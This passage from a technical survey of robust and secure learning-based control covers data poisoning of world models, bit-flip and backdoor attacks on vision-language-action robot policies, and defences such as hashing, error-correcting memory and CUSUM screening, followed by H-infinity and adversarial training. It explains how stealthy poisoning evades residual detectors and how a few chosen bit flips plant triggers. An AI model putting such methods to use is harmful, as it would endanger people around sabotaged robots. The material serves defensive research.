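The attacker cannot install this model directly, so in the second stage they pick the recorded transitions that differ most from the harmful model's predictions and alter their next states. Ordinary training on the altered data then moves the learned model's parameters towards the harmful ones. A penalty keeps each change about as large as the original model's normal prediction error. In the temperature example, a harmful model could differ from an accurate one only under strong cooling, and altering the few records of strong cooling might be enough to produce it.

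The main experiments used TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a world model and plans three steps ahead with it. Hu and colleagues started from models trained on a million clean transitions and fine-tuned them on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could alter 10%. They compared SWAAP with a random version that skips the first stage and steers training towards randomly perturbed dynamics. They also installed the harmful model directly, to see how much damage it could do. These are the average returns on six of the twelve tasks:

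| Task | Clean | Random version | SWAAP | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Meta-World soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Meta-World push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP reduced the return by 4% to 25% across the twelve tasks, with a median of about 11%. On Meta-World push, the random version reduced it by 17% and SWAAP by only 8%, so searching for a harmful model did not always make the attack stronger. The gap between the last two columns also shows that a harmful model can be hard to reach by altering a limited number of records.

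These losses are modest partly because the chosen settings favour stealth. With a weaker stealth penalty, the return on humanoid-walk fell to 521, although it varied widely between episodes (standard deviation 332). The planner's settings mattered even more. In a test with 1,024 candidate plans, poisoning lowered the humanoid-walk return from 875 to 656 when the agent planned three steps ahead, and from 812 to 87 with six steps. Each figure comes from only ten episodes, but the difference is large and is consistent with model errors accumulating over the horizon. A designer who lengthens the horizon should therefore repeat any poisoning tests.

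More clean data helped, but only gradually. With 500 altered transitions, the return rose from 521 to 679 when the dataset grew from 5,000 to 25,000 transitions. The attack also worked on DINO-WM, a world model that uses camera images. Altering 15% of the data lowered its success rate on a pushing task from 92% to 77%.

### Screening the data and the updated model

A designer who still has the original model can use its residuals to screen new data. Hu and colleagues tested a sequential method called CUSUM, which adds up unusually large residuals along a trajectory:

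S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − m − c)

Here r(k) is the size of the residual, m is the median residual on clean data, and c is an allowance for normal variation. The trajectory's score is the highest value of S. With m = 0.3 and c = 0.1, ten consecutive residuals of 0.5 raise S to 1, while any number of residuals of 0.35 leaves it at zero.

On Meta-World push, this test had an AUC of 0.864 against a crude form of the attack, and caught 40% of the altered trajectories while wrongly flagging 6% of the clean ones. Against the stealthy form, it did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.509 and 8% caught, because the attacker had kept the residuals at their normal size. To steer training, however, the changes have to push the model in a consistent direction, so a test of the residuals' direction in similar situations might do better. Hu and colleagues did not try one, but they acknowledge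 that stronger detectors might succeed.

Discarding suspicious transitions can make a controller perform worse. On humanoid-walk, a method called TRIM, set to drop the 20% of transitions with the largest residuals during training, lowered the return under attack from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed clean transitions and kept the altered ones. If it removed only clean ones, the altered share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. That increase alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since altering 20% of the data without TRIM still left a return of 317. The discarded transitions may have been the ones that would have corrected the model most, although both results varied widely between episodes.

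Checking the updated model may work better than checking the data. After the stealthy attack, the model's relative prediction error on real transitions rose from 0.080 to 0.171 on Meta-World push, but only from 0.092 to 0.110 on humanoid-walk. Hu and colleagues treat this comparison as a late defence because the controller may already have caused harm by the time anyone measures the error in operation. But a designer with trusted recordings can make the comparison before deployment, and can also run the old and new models on the same simulated tasks. These checks require protected recordings and enough test episodes to detect a loss of about 10%.

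The original model is a useful reference only if it was clean. If the plant has changed, the designer cannot tell from the original model whether a change to the model is legitimate, and needs new recordings from a trusted source.

### What a flipped bit does to a controller

An attacker who can change the stored parameters does not need to influence training. Computers store each parameter as bits, and low voltage, ageing or radiation can flip some of them. An attacker can also flip bits deliberately through Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that neighbouring rows lose charge. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and lowered the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%.

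The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Suppose the temperature controller stores its gain in eight bits, as an integer that it multiplies by 0.01:

| Bit flipped | Stored integer | Gain | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −79 | −0.79 | 0.41 |
| Lowest | −80 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| Second highest | −15 | −0.15 | 1.05 |
| Highest (the sign bit) | 49 | 0.49 | 1.69 |

Either of the two highest bits makes the loop unstable, while a flip in any of the other six leaves it stable.

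In a neural network with millions of parameters, most single bit flips have little effect. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used gradients to find the damaging ones in an image classifier. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. For learned drone navigation, *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) found that the last layer was the most vulnerable, because it directly determines the drone's actions. *BERRY* (2023) trains policies with random bit errors so that they tolerate faulty memory. This helps against accidental errors, but the training rarely includes flips in the bits that an attacker would choose.

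### Bit flips in vision-language-action models

Two studies from 2026 attacked vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and instructions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared models that store their weights in eight bits but produce actions in different ways. OpenVLA chooses each action from a list of discrete values. π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. The results on one set of simulated tasks were:

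| Model | Success without flips | Chosen flips that reduced success to zero | Success after 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 88% | 3 | 80% |
| π0 | 70% | About 100 | Close to the original |
| π0.5 | 93% | 300 | 97% |

On three other sets of tasks, one to five flips were enough to defeat OpenVLA. Only one was needed on the set with the longest tasks, where small errors have more time to build up. A single flip also defeated OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs actions directly as continuous numbers.

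The damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers, which differed between models. In OpenVLA, they were in an early layer of the language network. In OpenVLA-OFT, they were in that layer and in the action head, which produces the final movement. In π0, they were mostly in the last layer of the action expert, a separate network that generates the movements.

Flow matching may make a model harder to attack, but 100 bit flips is not a safety margin, because a better search might need fewer. An earlier version of the attack needed about 1,000 flips on π0, and Gao and colleagues cut this to 100 by changing what the search optimised.

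The researchers also tested a real robot arm that had to place a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the original π0.5 weights, in 16 of 20 with 100 random changes, and in none of 20 with 100 chosen changes. They wrote the altered values into the model themselves, so the trials show that the changes affect the robot, but not that an attacker could flip those particular bits in its memory. The trials also don't show whether the choice of bits or the choice of layer caused the difference, because 99 of the chosen changes were in the output layer and the random ones were spread across the model.

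Bit flips can also plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues tried this, but their altered model failed even without the trigger. Zhao, Liu and colleagues succeeded with 68 flips in *FlipVLA* (2026). Sixty flips made one internal signal respond to a red mug, and the other eight amplified that signal enough to disrupt the robot's actions. In simulation, the success rate fell to between 0% and 9.9% with the mug in view, and by at most 1.5 percentage points in ordinary scenes. The attack worked on OpenVLA-OFT and on GR00T N1.7, which uses flow matching.

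In this study, 68 random flips also reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to zero. This is probably because the attack targeted 16-bit floating-point weights, in which flipping the highest exponent bit can turn a small weight into an extremely large one. On average, about 4 in 68 random flips would hit that bit. Eight-bit integers limit how much a flip can change a weight, so they protect against random errors but not against carefully chosen ones.

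### Detecting, correcting and limiting changes to weights

In the simplest check, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the model file and signs it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Before loading the model, the operator recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. This takes one pass through the file and reveals any edit made after signing.

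A signature does not show that the model was clean when it was signed. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a backdoor into an agent's world model and distributes the agent through a third-party platform. When a physical trigger appears, the model's predictions lead the agent towards actions the attacker has chosen. None of the removal methods tested eliminated the backdoor completely without harming normal performance. An operator therefore needs to know who trained a model and on what data, as well as whether the file is intact.

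A check at loading also misses bits that flip later in memory. Operators can repeat the check while the controller runs, but each pass has to read every weight. For a model with 7 billion one-byte weights, that takes 35 milliseconds at a memory speed of 200 gigabytes per second, and the policy needs the same memory to compute its next action. Checking a linear controller takes negligible time. The gain matrix for the batch reactor has only eight entries, which a computer can compare with a protected copy at every step.

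Error-correcting memory works continuously and takes up 6.25% of the memory on the NVIDIA workstation GPUs studied in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It corrects one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detects two, but three flips can corrupt data without being detected. NVIDIA recommends it against Rowhammer, but Lin and colleagues still caused errors it could not correct. One GPU had about one detected but uncorrectable error per hour, and each made the GPU unusable until it was reset. A robot that relies on such memory therefore needs a safe way to stop when its GPU fails.

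Protecting only the most fragile weights takes less memory than protecting all of them. Gao and colleagues excluded one early layer of OpenVLA, 3.1% of its weights, from the attack and let the attacker search again. The model's task success rate was 80% after 3 flips and 60% after 100, compared with 90% without an attack. When they protected a random 3% of the weights instead, it was only 10% after 3 flips. Parity bytes for a full 7-billion-parameter model would take about 0.9 gigabytes, while covering 3.1% of the weights would take under 30 megabytes.

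However, the designer has to know which weights are fragile. Protecting only the action head of OpenVLA-OFT did not help, because the attack moved to the early language layer. Protecting 14% of π0's action expert failed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' flips in OpenVLA-OFT were in the projector, which connects the camera features to the language network, so protecting the language layers would not have prevented those flips.

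*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects a larger share of a model without using extra memory. It first measures how much accuracy drops when bits flip in each layer, then computes error-correcting codes for the most important bits of the fragile layers and hides these codes in the least important bits of the robust ones. A secret key determines how the weights are grouped, which makes it hard for an attacker to concentrate flips where they would overwhelm the correction. The method kept accuracy within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of the bits flipped.

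In Rahaman and colleagues' design, the checking hardware adds 0.41% to the chip area. The method stores its codes in the model's robust layers, which have room to protect up to about 48% of the model without extra memory. Rahaman and colleagues assume that errors do not hit the layers that hold the codes. They tested image classifiers and language models, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a robot policy, especially one that uses flow matching, where fragile weights may be more widespread.

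An operator can also run the policy and a trusted copy on a fixed set of recorded observations and compare their actions. This takes only a few extra runs of the policy, or one run per observation if the operator has stored the correct actions. The check should easily catch Gao and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA, in which three flips changed the actions by about 60% of their typical size. But it would miss Zhao and colleagues' backdoor unless a recorded scene contained a red mug.

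## Designing a linear controller for disturbances nobody modelled

A controller with data and weights that nobody has tampered with can still face a gust of wind, a heavier load or a plant that differs from its model. Its designer has to ask separately whether the closed loop withstands such disturbances and whether the learning process that produced the gain withstands errors in its own steps, because one doesn't guarantee the other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) points out that a learner can find the LQR gain despite estimation errors, and that this gain may still fail on a plant that differs from the model.

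### What the LQR gain withstands

On the temperature plant, the LQR gain of −0.79 amplifies the worst disturbance by 1/(1 − 0.41), about 1.7, and keeps the loop stable until the true coefficient A reaches about 1.79. These two results are equivalent, because if A is really 1.2 + δ, the plant behaves as if a disturbance w = δx were acting on it. The loop turns that disturbance into a deviation up to 1.7 times as large, which produces a new disturbance, and so on. The effect dies out if 1.7δ is below 1, so δ must stay below about 0.59.

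This is the small-gain theorem in its simplest form. The theorem is conservative for a constant fall in A, which could reach 1.41 before the loop became unstable, but it also covers mismatches with their own dynamics. If the mismatch acts after a long delay, a δ only slightly larger than 0.59 can destabilise the loop, whatever its sign.

### The disturbance as an opponent

H-infinity control treats the design as a game. The controller chooses u to make the following sum small, and an opponent chooses w to make it large:

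sum over all steps of x² + u² − γ²w²

The opponent pays γ² for each unit of squared disturbance. Without that price it would simply push without limit.

Suppose the future cost from a state x is Px². After the controller has acted, the next state would be z = 1.2x + u without a disturbance. The opponent then maximises P(z + w)² − γ²w². If P is below γ², the best choice is w = Pz/(γ² − P), and the result is Uz² with

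U = P/(1 − P/γ²)

The controller plans as in the LQR problem, but with U as the price of the next state:

P = 1 + 1.44U/(1 + U)

K = −1.2U/(1 + U)

When γ is very large, U equals P and the solution is the LQR gain. A smaller γ reduces the penalty on disturbances, which raises U and strengthens the gain. For this plant, a solution exists only if γ² exceeds 2.44, or γ exceeds about 1.56. Below that level, no controller can keep the opponent's payoff finite.

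The resulting gain satisfies

total of (x² + u²) ≤ Px(0)² + γ² × total of w²

for every disturbance sequence with a finite total. The level γ is therefore a guaranteed limit on amplification. Here the output includes the input as well as the temperature, so the amplification is larger than the 1.7 for temperature alone:

| Level γ | Gain | Actual worst amplification | Largest stable A | Cost from x = 1, no disturbance |
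|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (LQR) | −0.79 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| 3 | −0.87 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.97 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 1.7 | −1.11 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 2.25 |
| Approaching 1.56 | −1.20 | 1.56 | 2.20 | 2.44 |

The nominal cost rises slowly at first as the design becomes more robust. It increases by 1% at γ = 3, 6% at γ = 2 and 25% for the extreme design. The amplification also gives, through the small-gain theorem, a tolerance for simultaneous errors in A and B. The LQR gain tolerates any pair of errors whose squares add up to less than 0.46², and the gain for γ = 2 raises this limit to 0.56².

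Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on the disturbances. The next table gives the average cost per step under a constant disturbance of 0.1 and under independent random disturbances with a root-mean-square size of 0.1:

| Gain | Constant disturbance | Random disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.79 (LQR) | 0.046 | 0.0195 |
| −1.00 (γ = 2) | 0.031 | 0.0208 |
| −1.20 (limit) | 0.024 | 0.0244 |

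The LQR gain is best against random noise, but under a steady disturbance, such as an open window, it gives a cost function value almost twice that of the most robust gain.

Cui, Başar and Jiang also use a second interpretation of γ. Suppose the disturbances are random, but the designer minimises

(2γ²/T) log E[exp(total cost/(2γ²))]

over a long run of T steps, where E is the expected value. The exponential gives extra weight to runs with unusually high costs, so this is called risk-sensitive control. Its optimal gain is the same as in the game. A designer who dislikes rare expensive runs and one who fears a malicious opponent therefore end up with the same controller.

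To compute the controller's gain, Cui, Başar and Jiang alternate between two loops. The inner loop finds the worst disturbance for the current gain, and the outer loop improves the gain against that disturbance. The starting gain must already keep the amplification below γ. For γ = 2, the LQR gain does not meet this condition, but a gain of −0.9 does, and the outer loop then updates it to −1.01 and then to −1.00. A version for unknown plants learns from recordings of the state, the input and the disturbance w, so the designer must be able to inject a known disturbance while collecting data. Adversarial training of neural policies follows the same pattern, often with a second network generating the disturbances.

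### Errors inside the learning process

Policy iteration evaluates a gain and then uses the result to improve it. Pang and Jiang asked what happens if every evaluation is slightly wrong. On the temperature plant, each round requires estimates of two numbers, 1.2P and 1 + P, where P is now the cost of the current gain starting from x = 1. The new gain is minus the first estimate divided by the second.

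Suppose the learner always underestimates the first number by 0.1 and overestimates the second by 0.1. Starting from −0.5, the gain moves to −0.80, then −0.73, then −0.74, where it stays. The optimal gain is −0.79, and the final cost is only 0.6% above the minimum.

Pang and Jiang prove that this behaviour is general. For any stabilising starting gain and any distance ε, there is an error limit δ such that, if every evaluation error stays below δ,

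- every later gain stabilises the plant;
- the cost matrix P ends up within ε of the optimal one.

If the errors fade to zero, the iteration reaches the optimum itself.

The proof treats the iteration as a dynamical system, with the round number as time and the evaluation error as the disturbance. Near the optimum, an exact round shrinks the distance e to the optimal cost matrix by at least some factor σ below 1, and an error adds at most a constant c times δ:

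e(i+1) ≤ σe(i) + cδ

The distance therefore settles at no more than cδ/(1 − σ), just as the temperature under a bounded disturbance settles within a band around its target. From a distant starting gain, exact policy iteration enters this region after finitely many rounds, and by continuity, policy iteration with small enough errors does too. Pang and Jiang call this property small-disturbance input-to-state stability.

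They tested it by running a learning algorithm 100 times per setting on a simulated plant with three states and random disturbances. As the number of samples rose from 200 to a million, the share of runs in which every gain was stabilising rose to one and the average excess cost fell towards zero. The algorithm did worse when the exploratory inputs were weak, because the same noise then caused larger errors in the estimates.

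Disturbances on the plant also enter the learning process through the data. *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Pang, Bian and Jiang, 2020) simulated a chemical reactor disturbed by a sum of 50 sine waves unknown to the learner. All the learned gains were stabilising, whether the starting gain was near the optimum or far from it, but a larger disturbance left the result further from the optimum.

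Song, Wu and Iannelli (2024), in *Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration*, prove similar bounds for errors in estimates of A and B that may change from round to round. Their results also cover value iteration, which skips the full evaluation and repeatedly applies the Riccati equation:

P ← 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P)

Starting from zero, this gives 1, 1.72, 1.91 and 1.95. Unlike policy iteration, value iteration with an exact model does not need a stabilising starting gain. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, policy iteration failed from a starting value of zero while value iteration succeeded. Their robustness theorem for value iteration still requires a start close to the optimum, and they have no explicit formula for how close. This limits the theorem's use as a certificate, because a designer learns that some safe error limit exists but not whether a particular dataset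 meets it.

### Why the errors must be small

Gradient methods show how abruptly such a guarantee can end. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2024), in *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows*, use the continuous-time plant ẋ = x + u with u = −zx, which is stable for z above 1. Its cost, averaged over starting states of typical size 1, has the gradient

1/2 − 1/(z − 1)²

The gradient is zero at the optimum, z = 2.41, and approaches 1/2 as z grows. The pull back towards the optimum is therefore never stronger than 1/2. A constant error in the learner's gradient has the following effect:

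| Error pushing z upwards | Final z | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.58 | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 4.16 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

This is the same weakness as in the plant with the arctangent, where a constant disturbance of 2 could overpower the restoring term. The example corrects Sontag's earlier claim that the pull grows without limit. Cui, Jiang and Sontag prove that gradient flows for the LQR problem do tolerate small errors. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (2025) extends the result to algorithms that move in discrete steps, provided the steps are short enough. Cui, Başar and Jiang prove the same kind of robustness for both loops of their risk-sensitive method.

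Policy iteration also fails if the estimation error is large enough. If the learner has reached the optimum and then underestimates 1.2P by 1.9, the next gain is −0.15 and the closed-loop factor is 1.05. Because this factor is above 1, the loop is unstable and the next round has no finite cost to evaluate.

A deliberate attack can easily cause an error of this size. Digge and colleagues' shift of −2 makes A look like −0.8, so the learner estimates −0.8P instead of 1.2P, an error of 3.9 at the optimal P. Every round uses the same records, so the error recurs and further iteration does not average it out. Starting from a gain of zero, which stabilises the apparent plant, the learner converges smoothly to the harmful gain of +0.46.

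A smaller attack may also succeed, because a small change to poorly varied records can produce a large error in the estimates. The theorems limit that error, not the size of the changes to the records. A designer who suspects bounded tampering needs a method that explicitly allows for it, such as Kaminaga and Sasahara's.

Policy iteration can help detect the false records. Suppose the operator knows from experience that a gain of −0.5 keeps the real temperature stable. Evaluating that gain on the false records gives a cost of −1.8, which is impossible because the cost is a sum of squares. Any shift of 2 or more produces such a contradiction, because no gain then stabilises both the real plant and the one described by the false records.

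### Learning from disturbances as they arrive

An H-infinity gain prepares for the worst disturbance even if it never comes. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, consider this "overly pessimistic" and let the controller adapt to the disturbances it meets. If the controller knows A and B and measures the state exactly, it can work out each disturbance one step later:

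w(k−1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1) − u(k−1)

It then acts on the last H disturbances as well as the state:

u(k) = Kx(k) + M₁w(k−1) + … + M_H w(k−H)

The gain K is fixed and stabilising, and the controller learns the weights M. If the disturbance is always 0.1, the LQR gain alone leaves the temperature 0.17 above its target. Adding M₁ = −1 cancels the disturbance, brings the temperature to the target and cuts the cost per step from 0.046 to 0.010. But if the disturbance changes sign at every step, the same weight doubles the deviation, so the controller has to keep adjusting the weights.

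Adjusting M is easier than adjusting K. A disturbance from j steps ago affects the temperature in proportion to (1.2 + K)^j, which makes the cost a complicated function of K. The state depends linearly on M, so a cost that is convex in the state and input is also convex in M. At each step, the algorithm computes the cost the current weights would have produced over the recent past, then moves them slightly in the direction that lowers it.

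Agarwal and colleagues measure success by regret:

regret = cost of the learner − cost of the best fixed gain in hindsight

An adversary may choose bounded disturbances and a new convex cost at every step. Regret is the controller's total cost minus that of the best fixed gain, chosen from a set of gains for which the effect of past disturbances decays at some minimum rate. After T steps, the regret is at most of order √T log T, so the average excess cost per step tends to zero. Between ten thousand and a million steps, the bound on that average falls by a factor of about seven.

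Later papers improve the rate or widen the comparison. The entries below all assume a known linear plant and omit constants:

| Work | Costs | Compared with | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Convex | Stable fixed gains | √T log T |
| *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) | Quadratic, known in advance | Fixed gains | Logarithmic in T |
| Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* | Convex | Stable fixed gains | √T |
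| Xu | Convex | N chosen policies | √(T log N) |
| Xu | Strongly convex | N chosen policies | log N, however long the run |

Xu's N policies can be nonlinear and otherwise unrelated, provided their trajectories stay within a bounded distance of one another and the cost of moving between them is bounded. The algorithm simulates what each policy would have done under the actual disturbances, gives more weight to those that would have done well, and steers the plant along the weighted average of their trajectories. On the temperature plant, the two policies could be the gains −0.79 and −1.20. The learner would then do nearly as well as the LQR gain in random noise and nearly as well as the robust gain under a steady push, without knowing in advance which disturbance to expect. Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, obtain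 √T regret against the best steady state that an affine controller (a gain plus a constant offset) could maintain.

The best controller in hindsight, used as a benchmark, can be one that no careful engineer would install. Under a constant disturbance of 0.1, the best gain in hindsight is −2.1, among gains with a closed-loop factor of at most 0.9 in magnitude. Its cost is 0.015 per step, about a third of the LQR cost, but it amplifies an alternating disturbance tenfold.

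If A and B are unknown, the method in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) first explores to estimate them, then controls the estimated plant, treating the effect of estimation errors as part of the disturbance. This works if the estimates are close to the true values. If poisoned records made A look like −0.8, the apparent disturbance would be w + 2x, which grows with the state and so breaks the assumption that disturbances are bounded.

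### What each promise allows

A worst-case gain limits total energy and regret limits total excess cost, but neither by itself rules out one very large deviation. Suppose a disturbance of 0.1 lasts for 10,000 steps, so its squares add up to 100. A guarantee with γ = 2 then allows the squared outputs to add up to 400, which could in principle be a single deviation of 20 degrees. A fixed linear gain would never behave like that, but a controller that is still learning might. A regret bound of exactly √T allows an excess cost of 100 over the same period, enough for one deviation of 10 degrees.

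Input-to-state stability limits the deviation at every step, but it does not require the multiplier on the disturbance to be small or the controller to be efficient.

| Promise | What it limits | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gain | Total squared output relative to total squared disturbance | A brief, large deviation after many small disturbances |
| Sublinear regret | Average excess cost over a chosen set of policies | Rare, expensive failures, or a poor result if all the chosen policies are poor |
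| Input-to-state stability | Deviation at every step | A large multiplier and a high running cost |

Regret does imply stability under some conditions. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) compares a fixed linear gain with the best sequence of inputs in hindsight. It proves that the gain's regret grows at most linearly with time if and only if the closed loop is stable. This result requires a cost that keeps penalising large states, and it can fail with a discounted cost. For example, the gain of −0.12, which is optimal for a discount factor of 0.1, has bounded regret but leaves the temperature plant unstable. The theorem also does not cover controllers whose gains depend on past measurements, as they do in most online learning.

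For a hard temperature limit, the relevant number is the largest deviation that can ever occur. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculates the lowest value any controller can guarantee for a plant with one state whose coefficient A is unknown. If A lies within Δ of a known centre, disturbances stay below W and the plant starts at its target, that value is

W(1 + Δ)

The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of A that fit the measurements so far, and applies the gain that would bring the state to zero if A were at the midpoint. Suppose A lies between −0.8 and 3.2, with disturbances up to 0.1. No fixed gain can stabilise all these plants. In the worst case, A is 3.2 and the first disturbance moves the temperature to 0.1. The controller assumes A = 1.2 and applies −0.12. With another disturbance of 0.1, the temperature rises to 0.3. Only one value in the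 interval, 3.2, fits that measurement, so from then on the controller cancels the deviation exactly, leaving only the latest disturbance.

Deliberate exploration would make the worst case larger, because the plant amplifies each test signal before the controller can use what the signal reveals. When Δ is at least 1, a controller that explores and then settles on a fixed gain at least doubles the part of the peak above W. Ho also proves that regret bounds are "blind to the worst-case peak in both directions". These exact results hold only for plants with one state, and how far they extend is an open question.

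Ho's controller needs a correct initial interval, but running it can sometimes reveal that the interval is wrong. If poisoned records led the designer to expect A between −1.3 and −0.3, the controller would respond to a deviation of 0.1 with an input of +0.08. With no further disturbance, the real plant would move to 0.2. That step is possible only if A lies between 0.2 and 2.2, which rules out every value in the designer's interval.

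## Training neural policies against disturbances and changed dynamics

A walking robot has many more states than the plants in the linear examples, and its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Designers usually train neural policies for such robots in a simulator. To make a policy robust, they can vary the simulator at random, train an opponent that pushes on the robot, or optimise the policy for the worst dynamics in a chosen set. They can also let the controller estimate the disturbance during operation and respond to that estimate.

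### Varying the simulator at random

Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters m for each training episode. A single policy π has to cope with all of them, and training aims to

maximise the average of J(π, m) over the drawn parameters

where J is the expected return. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) lists these ranges for a humanoid robot:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction | 0.5 to 1.25 |
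| Mass of each link | 80% to 120% of normal |
| Centre of mass of the base | Shifts of up to 0.1 m |
| Gains of the joint controllers | 75% to 125% of normal |
| Control delay | 20 to 40 milliseconds |
| Pushes | 0.5 m/s, every 10 seconds |

Randomisation requires no extra network and may be necessary for a policy to work on a real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived about as well in simulation as one trained with it. But on the real bicycle, policies trained without it vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

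The drawback is that one policy has to suit every draw. Suppose the temperature plant's A is either 0.8 or 1.6, with equal probability. A gain of about −1 gives the lowest average cost. Starting from x = 1, its cost is 2.08 on the first plant and 3.13 on the second, compared with 1.37 and 2.90 for gains designed for each plant separately.

Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem on a Crazyflie, a drone that weighs about 32 grams. They trained one policy without disturbances and another with random torques and random forces of up to 0.1 newtons along each axis, about a third of the drone's weight. When the real drone hovered without a load, its position error was 11.1 cm with the policy trained on disturbances and 7.4 cm with the other. The policy trained on disturbances also made the drone oscillate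 so badly that the researchers considered it unsafe to fly with a payload.

A third policy, trained in the same randomised simulator but given the forces and torques as inputs, had an error of 3.8 cm, so the randomisation itself was probably not the cause of the oscillation. The second policy had no direct information about the disturbance it faced, so it reacted strongly even in calm air.

An average, like a guaranteed return, can hide rare failures. A policy that scores 100 in 99% of the randomised episodes and 0 in the rest has a higher average than one that scores 97 every time, so training would select it, although a designer of a safety-critical robot would probably choose the second.

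### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training replaces the random draws with a second network, the adversary, which learns to choose harmful disturbances. It may push on the plant, change the policy's actions or falsify its observations. The objective is

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

where ν is the adversary's policy and every disturbance stays within a set limit. A typical training loop

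1. runs the controller and the adversary together in the simulator and stores the results;
2. trains a critic to predict the long-run cost from the state, the action and the disturbance;
3. changes the controller's parameters to lower that cost;
4. changes the adversary's parameters to raise it.

The designer removes the adversary after training.

An adversary that is too strong leaves the controller nothing useful to learn. Suppose the temperature controller's input must stay between −1 and 1, and the adversary adds 2 at every step. Even with full cooling, the temperature deviation rises from 0 to 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and keeps growing. Every policy fails, and the controller gets no practice at holding a temperature near its target. If the disturbance is limited to 0.5, only a good policy can keep the temperature under control, so the learner can use the returns to tell good policies from bad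 ones.

A fixed limit is hard to choose in advance. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead let the adversary maximise a ratio, which the controller minimises:

expected discounted cost / expected discounted squared disturbance

Suppose a stronger push raises the cost by 20% and the squared disturbance by 30%. An ordinary adversary would choose the stronger push, but one that maximizes the ratio of cost to squared disturbance would not, because the push lowers that ratio. For a given adversary, the controller still reduces its cost.

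If the plant starts away from its target, the cost is positive even without a disturbance, so an adversary could make the ratio very large by applying almost no disturbance. Lee and Lee's algorithm adds 1 to the estimates it divides by to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, which also weakens this incentive.

They tested the method, called CoDRA, on two simulated carts, one balancing a single pendulum and the other a double pendulum, with 20 training runs per method. The adversary could apply forces of up to 5 to the double pendulum. After training, Lee and Lee applied constant forces and measured the cost:

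| Constant force | CoDRA | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (trained with random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (trained with random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (ordinary adversary) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (ordinary adversary) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes under CoDRA and in 54% to 100% under the five methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, which exceeded the training limit, it fell in 78% of episodes under CoDRA. These forces did not respond to the controller, so a deliberate attack could do more damage. The ratio resembles the squared H-infinity norm, but Lee and Lee point out that it gives no formal guarantee because it involves one learned adversary instead of the worst possible disturbance.

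### Disturbances the policy did not train on

A policy may resist the disturbance it trained on and still fail under another. The single pendulum shows this clearly. The last column gives the cost for the most harmful of fifteen combinations of pole and cart mass:

| Training | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Most harmful masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
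| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary adversary | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Training with random masses gave the lowest cost when the masses changed and the highest under a large force. Training with random forces gave the highest cost when the masses changed and did not help even against a large constant force. CoDRA was not the best in any column, though most of its gaps from the best method were within the variation between training runs. On the double pendulum it performed well under most changes of mass, but its cost was 6.17 with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

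Training against learned disturbances also makes policies robust to random ones in some cases. In *Keep on Going* (2025), a randomised simulator and a learned adversary applied the same kinds and sizes of perturbation to legged robots. The random perturbations sharply reduced the success rate of one group of policies but had no effect on policies trained against the adversary.

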